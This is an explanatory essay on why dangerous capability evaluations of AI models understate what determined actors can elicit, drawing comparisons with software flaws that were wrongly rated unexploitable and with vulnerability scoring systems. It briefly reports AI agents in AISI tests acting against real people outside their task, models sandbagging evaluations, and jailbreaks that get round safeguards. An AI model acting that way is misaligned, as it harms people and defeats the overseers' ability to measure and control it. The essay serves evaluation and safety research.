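# Why dangerous capability evaluations may underestimate what determined actors can elicit

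## What does a dangerous capability evaluation measure, and what can it miss?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers run these evaluations before releasing a model and sometimes during development. Government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and independent evaluators such as the nonprofit METR also run them. Most evaluations cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or autonomy, a loose term that includes a model's ability to act for long stretches without human direction and to speed up AI research.

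The tests take different forms. For biology, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes expert-written evaluations that cover five stages of making a biological weapon, from first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. In cybersecurity tests, the model often has to carry out the attack. For Astra, a model OpenAI released in September 2026, testers took 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how often the model could turn one into a working attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also reports expert-led tests against a hardened browser and operating system.

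AISI has given models internet access in some cyber tests because an attacker would have it, but this realism carries risk. In August 2026, the institute disclosed that AI agents had used the access to act against real people, which was outside their task, and it paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls and could resume most of its testing.

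### How a score becomes a decision

Evaluation scores matter because companies have tied decisions to them. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities it will watch for and what it will do when a model has one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue that a good framework contains an if-then rule: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, protections of matching strength must be in place, and if the company cannot provide them, it pauses. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria that draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. The frameworks still have some legal weight, because California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish one and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own.

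OpenAI's framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and must have safeguards against misuse before release, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring. A model at Critical opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and needs safeguards even during development. Every model the policy covers first goes through automated tests with cutoffs set in advance. The results go to an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper study by human experts or outside testers. The company's leadership then approves or rejects the group's recommendation. If the automated scores stay below the cutoffs, the group may recommend no further action, so a score that underestimates a dangerous model can keep it from being studied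 further.

With Astra, by contrast, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, after delaying parts of the model's development and release, it had rated Astra Critical, its first such rating. Two days later, it released Astra with stronger protections, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way.

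Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also maps thresholds to protections, but its assessments come in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The assessments depend heavily on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to confidently rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took assessments more subjective than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. In November Anthropic declared that it had met a threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected of future models.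 Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company had said the day before that its newest model did not meet the threshold, and that both statements can be true.

### Elicitation

A model's score on a task can vary. Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can, and evaluators can do this in several ways.

- They can word the prompt so that the model plans, or breaks the task into parts, before it answers.
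- They can give it tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter or the internet.
- They can build a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. The model proposes a step, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next. Some scaffolds run several copies of the model that criticise one another's work.
- They can fine-tune it, which means training the finished model further on selected examples.
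- They can raise the token budget, the amount of text, in tokens (word pieces), that the model may read and write in one attempt. They can also pay for many attempts and keep the best.

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes elicitation as part science, part craft, and notes that methods transfer poorly from one model or task to another. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as increasing training compute five- to twentyfold would.

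OpenAI aims to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract from a model. It therefore tests at the highest settings, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If it planned to release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run and modify it, it would also test with fine-tuning. Evaluations have sometimes fallen short of such standards. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason step by step, though it judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low.

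### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation got out of a model and what a given actor could get out of the same model. A little notation makes this exact. Fix a task and a way of scoring it. Let C∗(m, b) be the best score that any method costing at most b gets from model m, where the cost covers money, computing time and skilled labour. Evaluators with budget b₁ record some score E, which cannot be higher than C∗(m, b₁). An actor with a larger budget b₂ can buy everything the evaluators could have bought, and more. Therefore

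E ≤ C∗(m, b₁) ≤ C∗(m, b₂)

and the gap for that actor splits into two parts:

C∗(m, b₂) − E = [C∗(m, b₁) − E] + [C∗(m, b₂) − C∗(m, b₁)]

The first bracket is what the evaluators missed within their own budget. The second is what the larger budget adds.

In a hypothetical example, evaluators spend $20,000 testing a model on 100 hacking tasks, and it solves 20. With the best method available for $20,000, it would have solved 35, and with the best available for $1 million, 60. The evaluators' result is therefore 40 tasks below what $1 million could elicit, with 15 of those due to their method and 25 to their smaller budget. If a safety framework set its threshold at 50 tasks, the best $20,000 method would still have left the model below it, so a better method alone would not have changed the decision.

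The word "any" in the definition covers methods that nobody has thought of yet. If someone invents an inexpensive scaffold a year after the test and it raises the old model's score, the increase belongs in the first bracket, even though nobody could fairly blame the evaluators for it. Because unknown methods count, nobody can observe C∗ directly. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have elicited a capability as well as possible. They cite a case in which a new scaffold raised one model's score from 5% to 71% on a set of software attacks.

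C∗(m, b₂) is also a ceiling for the actor, and a clumsy actor may fall well short of it. The gap can be negative for an actor with less money than the evaluators. If the model can complete at most 12 tasks on a $500 budget, an evaluation that recorded 20 has overstated what a hobbyist with $500 could do. The gap therefore depends on which actor we consider. The worry about underestimates concerns determined actors, meaning people or groups with the skill, money, time and motive to keep trying after the first failures. Anthropic describes one such team in its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, a programme with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top-tier universities.

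The inequality holds only if both sides face the same task, under the same scoring, with the same access to the model. Any of these conditions can fail. A real attack may be harder or easier than the benchmark that stands in for it. Scoring that counts only complete solutions will miss a partial one that a skilled person could finish by hand. Access differs most, because a customer using a website cannot use every method available to someone who has the weights, while the developer's own testers may have a version without refusals that customers never see. With unequal access, the larger budget no longer guarantees the higher score. E must also be averaged over enough runs that luck does not push it above what the method would normally achieve.

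### One success, many failures

A single success proves that the model can do the task, at least under the conditions of the test, but a failure shows only that these testers, with this effort, did not get the model to do it. The recorded score is therefore a lower bound on capability. In its own framework, OpenAI describes any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and techniques keep improving.

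The success does have to be genuine. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known software flaws, but OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have been trained on the material. OpenAI used the set of 20 newer V8 flaws to address this concern.

A model's failure on a test is some evidence that it lacks the capability, and the evidence is stronger after months of expert effort than after an afternoon. Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests for misuse could work in principle if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous capabilities, but they think it extremely likely that current tests do not meet this condition. Readers of a result need to know, at a minimum, how hard the testers tried. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model is really a claim about a testing configuration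 if it does not describe the elicitation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should report their results to the public as lower bounds and disclose the test conditions.

All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. A model might underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and then harder elicitation may not help. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that behavioural tests set no upper bound on capability unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability.

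### Two things that look like underestimation

Someone may do real harm with a model that its developer had cleared even if the evaluation measured its capability correctly, because the developer may have relied on safeguards that then failed. How well refusals and filters resist attack is a separate quantity from capability. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures it for chemical and biological misuse as the chance that a jailbreak, a trick for getting around the safeguards, works within one attempt. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for cyber misuse, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra was much more capable at cyberattacks. Confusing the two quantities can also make a model look safer than it is. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for such tests, warns that a developer can improve a model's safety score by tuning a filter, without reducing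 what the underlying model can do.

In the other case, the model itself is better. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High for cyber capability and, a few months later, rated Astra as Critical. This is no evidence that Sol's rating was too low, because m changed, in the notation above, and b did not. To show that an evaluation underestimated a model, someone has to get more out of that same model.

### The software comparison

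A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone break its security, and publicly known ones get a CVE number in a shared catalogue. A proof of concept is code that only triggers the flaw, for instance by crashing the program, while a functional exploit uses the flaw to its full effect. Some exploits cause only denial of service, which stops a program, while far more serious ones allow remote code execution, which lets the attacker run commands on the machine from afar. OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber refers to "functional zero-day exploits", where a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. In testing, Astra built a chain of functional zero-day exploits that, when the browser opened a prepared file, broke out of the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

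Suppose a researcher finds and publishes a malformed file that crashes a program, and an expert has to judge whether a patient attacker could use the crash to run commands. If the expert tries for a week and fails, the result is only a lower bound on what an attacker could do, just as a failed test is only a lower bound on what a model can do. Software security is therefore a useful comparison. Its experts have made such judgements for decades, and attackers have sometimes proved them wrong with working code, so there is a public record of ratings and revisions to check for errors. Dangerous capability evaluations are too new to have much of a record. AI companies are already borrowing methods from software security. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that in November 2026 the industry's Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style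 of CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software vulnerabilities. It grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

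## Which software flaws were wrongly judged unexploitable?

Software companies usually rate a flaw soon after they learn of it, before anyone has tried hard to exploit it, and some of those ratings have turned out far too low. Public records of four cases between 2014 and 2026 show what the first judgment was and who overturned it. These cases are well known because the judgment failed, so they can show how such errors happen but not how common they are.

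### Ivanti Connect Secure, 2025

Employees use Ivanti Connect Secure, a network appliance, to log in to their company's network from outside. It must be reachable from the internet, and an attacker who takes it over gets a foothold inside the network. On 11 February 2025 Ivanti released a version that fixed, among many other things, a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Ivanti treated the flaw as an ordinary product bug and did not give it a CVE number until April.

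watchTowr's *Is The Sofistication In The Room With Us?* quotes Ivanti's statement that its evaluation had found the flaw "not to be exploitable as remote code execution". The company thought it too minor even to count as denial of service. Ivanti had a reason to rule out remote code execution, because the overflow restricted what an attacker could write. To take control through an overflow, an attacker typically overwrites a memory address that determines where the program continues, which is easier if they can use all 256 possible byte values. This overflow accepted only digits and periods, or 12 values including the zero byte that ends a piece of text. When the security company Rapid7 later examined the appliance's memory, it found nothing usable at any address those characters could form.

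Attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti's VPN appliances that had been wrongly judged unexploitable. SecurityWeek's *Chinese APT Pounces on Misdiagnosed RCE in Ivanti VPN Appliances* reported that Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, traced the earliest exploitation it could find to mid-March. Mandiant attributed the attacks to a suspected Chinese espionage group. According to CyberScoop's *China-backed espionage group hits Ivanti customers again*, the same group had been breaking into Ivanti's products since 2023, so it knew them well.

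In a post reproduced by GCVE, Mandiant judged it "likely" that the group studied the February patch and worked out from it how to attack older versions. Rapid7 states this as fact. The patch was hard to study because Ivanti had switched on general protections against exploits in the same release. When watchTowr, another security company, compared the old and new versions, it found thousands of changed functions. On 3 April, 51 days after the patch, Ivanti disclosed the flaw as critical and said that attackers had exploited it against a limited number of customers.

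### How much does it help to know that an exploit exists?

A week after the disclosure, Rapid7 had its own working exploit. Its researchers took about four business days to get from a first crash to running commands on the appliance. Rapid7's *Ivanti Connect Secure CVE-2025-22457 exploited in the wild* (2025) describes the flaw as "not trivial to exploit". NVD's *CVE-2025-22457*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, shows that Ivanti rated the attack complexity as high, while the government's analysts rated it as low.

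Four days of work in February might not have spared Ivanti the mistake, because Rapid7 began with several advantages. It had worked on the product before, watchTowr had published the cause of the flaw on 4 April, and, most importantly, Rapid7 knew that somebody had already exploited the flaw. Ivanti owned the source code and had found the flaw, but it did not know that there was an exploit to look for.

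Knowing in advance that a flaw is exploitable can save a team time. Suppose that one in ten overflows that look like Ivanti's is exploitable, and that four days of expert work always settles whether a given one is. A team that had to check every such flaw would spend an average of 40 days for each exploit it found, compared with four days for a team that already knew its flaw was exploitable.

Knowing that an exploit exists also affects when people give up. Suppose four days of work finds an existing exploit only half the time. After four days without success, the chance that a given flaw is exploitable falls from 10% to about 5%, and a manager with other bugs waiting has good reason to move on. Rapid7 would have known after the same four days that it had missed something.

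The attackers make a better comparison because nobody had told them that an exploit existed. If they did start from the February patch, they found the flaw and built the exploit within about a month of calendar time, but nobody outside knows how many people worked on it. No team in this case attacked the flaw without knowing it was exploitable and published its hours, so we can only guess how much work that knowledge saved. Rapid7's four days are good evidence of how much work the exploit took to build once people knew it was possible. They probably understate the work Ivanti would have needed to find that out, at least if we count the time spent on similar bugs that turn out to be unexploitable.

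### F5 BIG-IP, 2025 to 2026

F5's BIG-IP Access Policy Manager controls who can access a company's applications and data. On 15 October 2025, F5 disclosed a flaw in it, CVE-2025-53521, as a denial-of-service vulnerability. The original entry, preserved by GitHub (2025), describes only a crash and categorizes the flaw as a failure to limit resource use. F5 scored it 7.5 out of 10 on the CVSS severity scale.

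In March 2026 F5 recategorised the flaw as remote code execution and raised the score to 9.8. NCSC New Zealand's *CVE-2025-53521 affecting F5 Big-IP Access Policy Manager* (2026) repeats the company's explanation, "new information obtained in March 2026", which does not specify what the information was. On 27 March, F5 posted a notice of the updated advisory, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog, a public list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. SC Media dates F5's change to 28 March. The low rating had stood for a little over five months.

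MITRE's *BigIP APM Vulnerability* (2025), the current official record, lists the cause as a buffer overflow. F5 therefore seems to have misidentified the flaw, a more basic error than Ivanti's. Ivanti knew it had an overflow but underestimated what an attacker could do with it. If F5 believed its program was merely running out of resources, it had little reason to consider code execution.

The amount of work the attackers needed and the date they started are unknown. Help Net Security's *Attackers are exploiting RCE vulnerability in BIG-IP APM systems (CVE-2025-53521)* (2026) notes that F5's advisory gave no start date. On the day F5 first disclosed the flaw, it also confirmed that state-backed intruders had taken BIG-IP source code and information about undisclosed vulnerabilities. No public evidence connects that theft to the later attacks, but the attackers may have had information that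 an ordinary outside researcher would not.

F5 has since been more cautious when announcing crash flaws. In November 2026 it fixed six that could disrupt BIG-IP traffic. The Hacker News' *F5 Warns 6 Critical BIG-IP Flaws Can Crash Traffic in Specific Setups* (2026) reports that the company warned from the start that code execution might be possible in some configurations.

### Microsoft SPNEGO, 2022

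Microsoft initially underrated CVE-2022-37958, a flaw in SPNEGO NEGOEX, a part of Windows that lets two computers agree on how to authenticate each other. Microsoft patched it in September 2022 as information disclosure, meaning that an attacker could read private data. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, then discovered that an attacker could use it to run commands remotely without logging in, and Microsoft raised the rating to critical on 13 December.

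The two ratings differed greatly. IBM warned that the flaw could potentially support a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, and that it affected every version of Windows from Windows 7 on. Microsoft's new CVSS score was 8.1. The score would have been higher, but Microsoft rated the attack complexity as high because an attacker might need several attempts. IBM held back full technical details until the second quarter of 2023 so that defenders could install the patch. Its announcement gives no figure for Palmiotti's effort and no account of Microsoft's original reasoning, so we can tell from this case that a rating was badly wrong but not why.

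### glibc, 2014

In July 2014, Tavis Ormandy of Project Zero, Google's team for finding software flaws, described a flaw in the GNU C Library (glibc), a basic component of most Linux systems. The flaw made glibc write a single byte past the end of a block of memory. The byte was always zero, so an attacker could not choose its value. Ormandy thought the flaw was exploitable, but others doubted it because glibc by then had hardening, built-in checks that detect tampering with the records it keeps of its memory.

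In 1998 Olaf Kirch described how one misplaced zero byte, in a different region of memory, could lead to code execution, and Evans (2014) recalls that people were "surprised and horrified". The doubters thought this precedent no longer applied because of the hardening. Ormandy (2014), in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit*, complained that the issue had been "largely dismissed and downgraded in severity" and that work on a fix had made little progress.

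Project Zero settled the argument by building the exploit. One member of the team wrote a small practice program with the same kind of flaw, and the team took control of it. Chris Evans, also at Project Zero, then turned to a real program on Fedora, a version of Linux, and found it much harder to exploit. At one point every attempt ended in a crash because the computer read a value the attacker could not influence. Evans considered three other approaches and saw no way to make them work. He got past the problem by using a second, minor bug in the program, which failed to release memory it had finished with. Evans already knew from the practice program that a flaw of this kind could be exploited under easier conditions, a weaker form of the knowledge that Rapid7 would have in 2025.

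On 25 August 2014, Project Zero published an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. It had taken at most eight weeks from Ormandy's report, though again nobody published the hours of work. The exploit disproved the claim that the hardening had made such flaws unexploitable, and Evans placed that claim in a long history of "proclamations of non-exploitability that end up being neither advisable nor correct". The doubters were still partly right. The attacker needed an account on the machine, and the exploit worked on one 32-bit system, which Evans had chosen because it would be easier. In the same program on Ubuntu, another version of Linux, the length of a folder name happened to make the overflow harmless. Evans invited others to try for a 64-bit exploit.

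### OpenSSL, 2022: a rating that was too high

Experts have also overestimated how exploitable a flaw was. OpenSSL is a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. On 25 October 2022, its developers announced that they would fix a critical flaw on 1 November, and they kept the details secret until then. When they published the fix, they had lowered the severity rating of the flaw, CVE-2022-3602, from critical to high.

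A specially made certificate could overwrite four bytes of memory, and the OpenSSL developers first reasoned that such an overflow might lead to remote code execution. During the week, several organisations tested the flaw on real systems and reported that on some versions of Linux the four bytes landed in memory the program had not yet used, where they did no damage. On many other platforms, standard protections would probably limit an attack to a crash. OpenSSL's policy reserved the critical rating for flaws likely to allow code execution in common situations, and the developers no longer thought this flaw qualified.

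This downgrade also relied on obstacles to exploitation that a patient attacker might in principle have found a way around, as happened to Ivanti. But the developers had better evidence than Ivanti seems to have had, because several teams had looked at how the flaw behaved on actual machines. They also made a weaker claim, saying that code execution might still be possible on some platforms because anyone can compile OpenSSL in their own way. They still published the flaw as serious, with a fix, so a mistaken downgrade would have done less harm.

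### What the wrong judgments share

Ivanti and the people who doubted Ormandy each reasoned from a single obstacle. Ivanti's overflow accepted only a few characters, and glibc checked its records. Both obstacles were real, but each blocked only some of the routes to an exploit. To show that nobody can exploit a flaw, one has to rule out every route, including any that aren't visible in the flaw itself. Evans exploited the glibc flaw with the help of an unrelated bug in another program, which someone who studied only the glibc code would never have seen. It is unclear whether F5 or Microsoft reasoned in the same way, so the evidence for this pattern comes from two of the four cases.

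The people who gave the low ratings also appear to have done little to test them. No public account of the four cases describes them seriously trying to build an exploit first, though they may have tried in private. Ivanti's statement on how it handles vulnerabilities lists ease of exploitation among the factors it considers, so an untested guess about difficulty can directly lower a rating. watchTowr, otherwise scathing about Ivanti, concedes that exploitability is sometimes a judgment call. According to Rapid7, state-sponsored attackers have the time and expertise to develop complicated exploits, while the vendors judging the same flaws may not.

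However, I don't think limited resources explain all of Ivanti's error, because spending four days on one bug is feasible, even if doing so for every bug is not. At least part of the error probably corresponds to the part of the elicitation gap that evaluators miss even with the resources they have.

Evans concluded instead that arguing over whether a flaw is exploitable wastes time that developers could spend fixing it. A company that followed this advice would treat every memory error as dangerous until someone showed otherwise. OpenSSL's first rating came close to that approach, and it caused a week of alarm over a flaw that turned out to be less serious.

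The low ratings also slowed repairs. For glibc, the doubts delayed the fix itself. Ivanti, F5 and Microsoft had already released fixes, so the ratings mainly gave administrators less reason to install them quickly. Benjamin Harris, watchTowr's chief executive, told Cybersecurity Dive that F5's denial-of-service label "didn't immediately signal urgency" and that many administrators had probably prioritised the flaw accordingly. After F5 changed the label, the Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet for insecure systems, still counted more than 17,000 vulnerable addresses.

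The label cannot explain all of this delay. ThaiCERT's *Over 14,000 F5 BIG-IP APM Systems Exposed Online* (2026) cites Shadowserver's count of more than 14,000 systems still vulnerable in early April, after F5 had called the flaw critical and attacks had begun. Some of their owners would presumably have ignored a correct rating in October as well. In Ivanti's case, watchTowr expected that most administrators had routinely installed the February update. Those who had not were worse off than if Ivanti had recognised the danger, because attackers could learn about the flaw from the patch while customers had no warning that it mattered. Two related Ivanti products also had the flaw. Rapid7 reported that their fixes were not due until 19 and 21 April, more than two months after the first one, although Ivanti considered both products at lower risk.

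## How well do vulnerability scoring systems predict exploitation?

Famous failures such as Ivanti's are selected by their outcome, so they can't show how often such judgments are wrong. To measure that, researchers have to start from all the ratings, including the thousands that nobody remembers, and check what happened to each flaw afterwards. They can do this because several public systems rate flaws in bulk.

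Companies rely on vulnerability scores because they cannot fix every flaw at once. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities* (Mell and Spring, 2025) cites research in which attackers had exploited about 5% of known flaws, while companies fixed about 16% of the flaws in their systems each month. At that rate, companies could fix the exploited flaws if they knew which ones they were.

### How the four systems reach a rating

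CVSS scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions: whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, whether it requires an account or a user's help, and how much harm it does. A formula turns the answers into a number. In version 3.1, the part that covers exploitability is

8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

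where each answer has a fixed weight. Low complexity counts as 0.77 and high complexity as 0.44, so an analyst who judges an attack to be complex cuts this part of the score by 43%. The formula contains no data about attackers. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a comparison of CVSS and EPSS, notes that the basic score describes the flaw itself and is not a probability of exploitation over any period.

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a machine learning model to estimate the probability that someone will observe attackers exploiting a given flaw within the next 30 days. The model's inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age and description, online mentions and any public exploit code. It learns from attacks that a few security companies have detected on their customers' networks. Its designers deliberately left out whether attackers have already exploited the flaw, and Mell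 and Spring warn that the scores are therefore too low for flaws with a history of attacks.

SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a recommended action. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, describe the version that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, designed. An analyst works through four questions:

- Is anyone exploiting the flaw now, or is there a public proof of concept?
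- Would an attacker gain partial or total control of the software?
- Could an attacker automate the attack?
- How much do the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on the affected system?

The answers lead to one of four labels, ranging from Track (patch on the normal schedule) to Act (patch as soon as possible). Two organisations can correctly reach different labels for the same flaw, because the last answer depends on how each one uses the software.

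Microsoft's Exploitability Index reports judgments by the company's experts about flaws in its own products. Microsoft (2008) introduced the index to predict whether anyone would develop a functional exploit, on a scale from 1 (most likely) to 3. The current scale runs from 0 ("exploitation detected") to 3 ("exploitation unlikely"). Microsoft bases the ratings on recent attacks against similar flaws and on how costly and reliable a working exploit would be.

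| System | Result | What it estimates | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVSS | 0 to 10 | Severity of the flaw | None |
| EPSS | 0 to 1, updated daily | Probability of observed attacks | Next 30 days |
| SSVC | Track, Track*, Attend or Act | How urgently to respond | The present |
| Microsoft's index | 0 to 3 | Likelihood of exploitation | First 30 days in the early version; no stated period now |

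### Microsoft's early record

In the first half of 2009, Microsoft gave 41 flaws its top rating, meaning that a reliable exploit was likely within 30 days. It gave 46 others a rating of 2 or 3, meaning that an exploit would be unreliable or unlikely. According to Microsoft's own figures, reported by ITBusiness.ca (2009), exploits appeared within 30 days for 11 of the 41 top-rated flaws and none of the 46 others.

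Of the 41 flaws Microsoft flagged, 11 turned out to be exploited, so its precision was 27%. Its recall was 100%, because it had flagged all 11 of the flaws that were exploited.

The 27% was about twice the precision of a coin toss, though Andrew Storms, director of security operations at nCircle Network Security, called it "not as good as a coin toss". Exploits appeared for only 13% of the 87 flaws, so someone who flagged flaws by tossing a coin would have had a precision of about 13%. If the ratings had contained no information, the chance of all 11 exploits falling among the 41 top-rated flaws would have been about 1 in 9,000. Counting correct predictions is also misleading, because Microsoft got 57 of 87 right, but someone who predicted no exploits at all would have got 76.

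Storms's better objection was that the index did little to help customers decide what to patch first. Microsoft had given its top rating, a 1, to nearly half of the flaws. John Pescatore, an analyst at Gartner, said the company should tighten its criteria so that fewer flaws received a 1.

Microsoft had deliberately accepted false alarms. After the index's first month, Reavey (2008), who directed Microsoft's security response centre, wrote in *One Month Analysis* that the main measure of success was to avoid rating a flaw lower than it deserved, because an underrated flaw left customers at more risk than the company had told them. The rules also raised ratings, since a flaw received the top rating if a reliable exploit was likely on any supported version of the product, even if newer versions were much harder to attack (Microsoft, 2011).

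The absence of misses is weaker evidence than it looks, because 46 is a small number. Suppose that each low-rated flaw had the same chance p of an exploit appearing within 30 days, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no exploits at all is then (1 − p)⁴⁶, which falls to 5% when p is about 6.3%:

(1 − 0.063)⁴⁶ ≈ 0.05

With 95% confidence, the data rule out only miss rates above about 6%. At a true miss rate of 6%, Microsoft would underrate about three flaws in every 46.

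### What a 30-day count leaves out

The 6% limit applies only to exploits that became public within 30 days. In older data from Kenna Security and Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction*, 13% of exploits emerged a month or more after the flaw was published, and 1% after more than a year. If Microsoft's flaws had followed the same pattern, the number of exploits from early 2009 would have risen from 11 to 12 or 13. Even one late exploit for a low-rated flaw would have ended the perfect record.

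Secret exploits are a bigger problem, because outsiders cannot date or count them. A Microsoft spokesman quoted by ITBusiness.ca defended the company's ratings by saying that attackers could reliably exploit the other 30 top-rated flaws too, and that the lack of a published exploit did not make those ratings wrong. By the same reasoning, the lack of an exploit does not prove that the 46 low ratings were right. In a 30-day count, even the Ivanti flaw's low rating would have appeared correct, because Ivanti disclosed the attacks 51 days after its patch.

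### Flaws rated "less likely" that attackers later exploited

A count from August 2026 shows how much the window matters. In *Exploitation Less Likely* (2026), Everywan, which sells security services, looked at 24 Microsoft flaws with CVE numbers from 2025 and 2026 that CISA had added to KEV, its catalog of exploited flaws, so far in 2026. On the day of the patch, Microsoft had labelled 17 of them "exploitation detected", three "more likely" and four "less likely".

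The four flaws rated "less likely" entered the catalog 41, 64, 126 and 153 days after Microsoft published them. If Microsoft had repeated its 2009 exercise using catalog listings, it would again have found no misses within 30 days. The attacks may have begun before the listing dates, which do not show when exploitation started.

One of the four, CVE-2026-33824, was a flaw in the Windows service that sets up encrypted network connections. An attacker could potentially use it to run commands remotely without logging in, and it had a CVSS score of 9.8. Microsoft patched it on 14 April. On 30 July Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign in which attackers had used it against three VPN endpoints. CISA listed the flaw on 18 August. Two days later Microsoft's page still rated exploitation "less likely", because Microsoft's policy is not to revise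 the index after the first month.

The 17 flaws labelled "exploitation detected" don't measure Microsoft's ability to predict exploitation, because it already knew about those attacks. Microsoft had to predict exploitation for only the other seven, and it had rated four of them "less likely". Because "less likely" is by far the most common label, these results still suggest that the ratings were informative. In a small sample that includes flaws from 2023, Risk Based Prioritization's *Microsoft Exploitability Index* found 24 flaws rated "more likely", 163 rated "less likely" and 3 rated "unlikely". If those proportions also held for the flaws in Everywan's count, a flaw rated "more likely" was about five times as likely to enter the catalog as one with a lower rating, though with only seven flaws this is a very rough estimate.

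The miss rate can therefore look tiny or large depending on the denominator. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counted 845 Microsoft flaws in the first half of 2026. If the sample's proportions held, about 700 of them were rated "less likely". Even if all four misses had come from that half-year, they would be only about 0.6% of those 700 flaws. This figure is the relevant one for an administrator deciding whether a low-rated flaw can wait. The other fraction, four out of seven, shows how often the rater had played down flaws that attackers went on to exploit.

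A low rating also depends on how much effort the rater expects from attackers. Microsoft says an attack on a flaw with low exploitability may succeed only if "a dedicated attacker puts a lot of resources" into it. That describes a determined actor, and tools can reduce the resources such an actor needs. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the patches for 21 flaws in the core of Windows. Microsoft had rated exploitation "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of them. The model built proofs of concept for 13 of the 14 and used one flaw rated "unlikely" to gain full control of the machine.

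A proof of concept that only crashes Windows does not show that a rating was wrong. Strictly speaking, a functional exploit built in a laboratory does not either, because Microsoft's current index predicts what attackers will do. Xiao and colleagues conclude only that the ratings are calibrated to human researchers. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable agrees in KBI.Media's *Tenable Patch Tuesday Commentary* (2026), and points to a SharePoint flaw rated "less likely" that entered the KEV catalog on 1 July.

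### Comparing the systems on the same flaws

Koscinski and colleagues applied four scoring systems, CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and the Exploitability Index, to 600 flaws that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024. This Exploitability Index combines a neural network's estimate, based on the public description of a flaw, with how often attackers have exploited the same product before. The study did not test Microsoft's own index, which has the same name.

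The systems agreed very little. The researchers sorted the scores into bands and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between different systems ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. Only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four lists.

Some of this disagreement comes from comparing the scores by band. Most EPSS scores are close to zero, while most CVSS scores are in the upper half of their scale, so the two would rarely fall in the same band even if they ranked every flaw in the same order. When the researchers compared rankings, they found a weak to moderate correlation between CVSS and EPSS. The systems also measure different things, so a flaw that is severe but unattractive to attackers can reasonably have a high CVSS score and a low EPSS score.

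CISA had listed 13 of the 600 flaws as exploited. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of at least 7, but it put more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands. EPSS put only four flaws in its top three bands. Of the 13 exploited flaws, it scored nine below 10% and one above 70%, and it had no score for the other three. This isn't a fair test of EPSS as a forecast, because the researchers took all the scores on a single day in July, when attackers may already have exploited many of the flaws, and EPSS ignores past exploitation by design.

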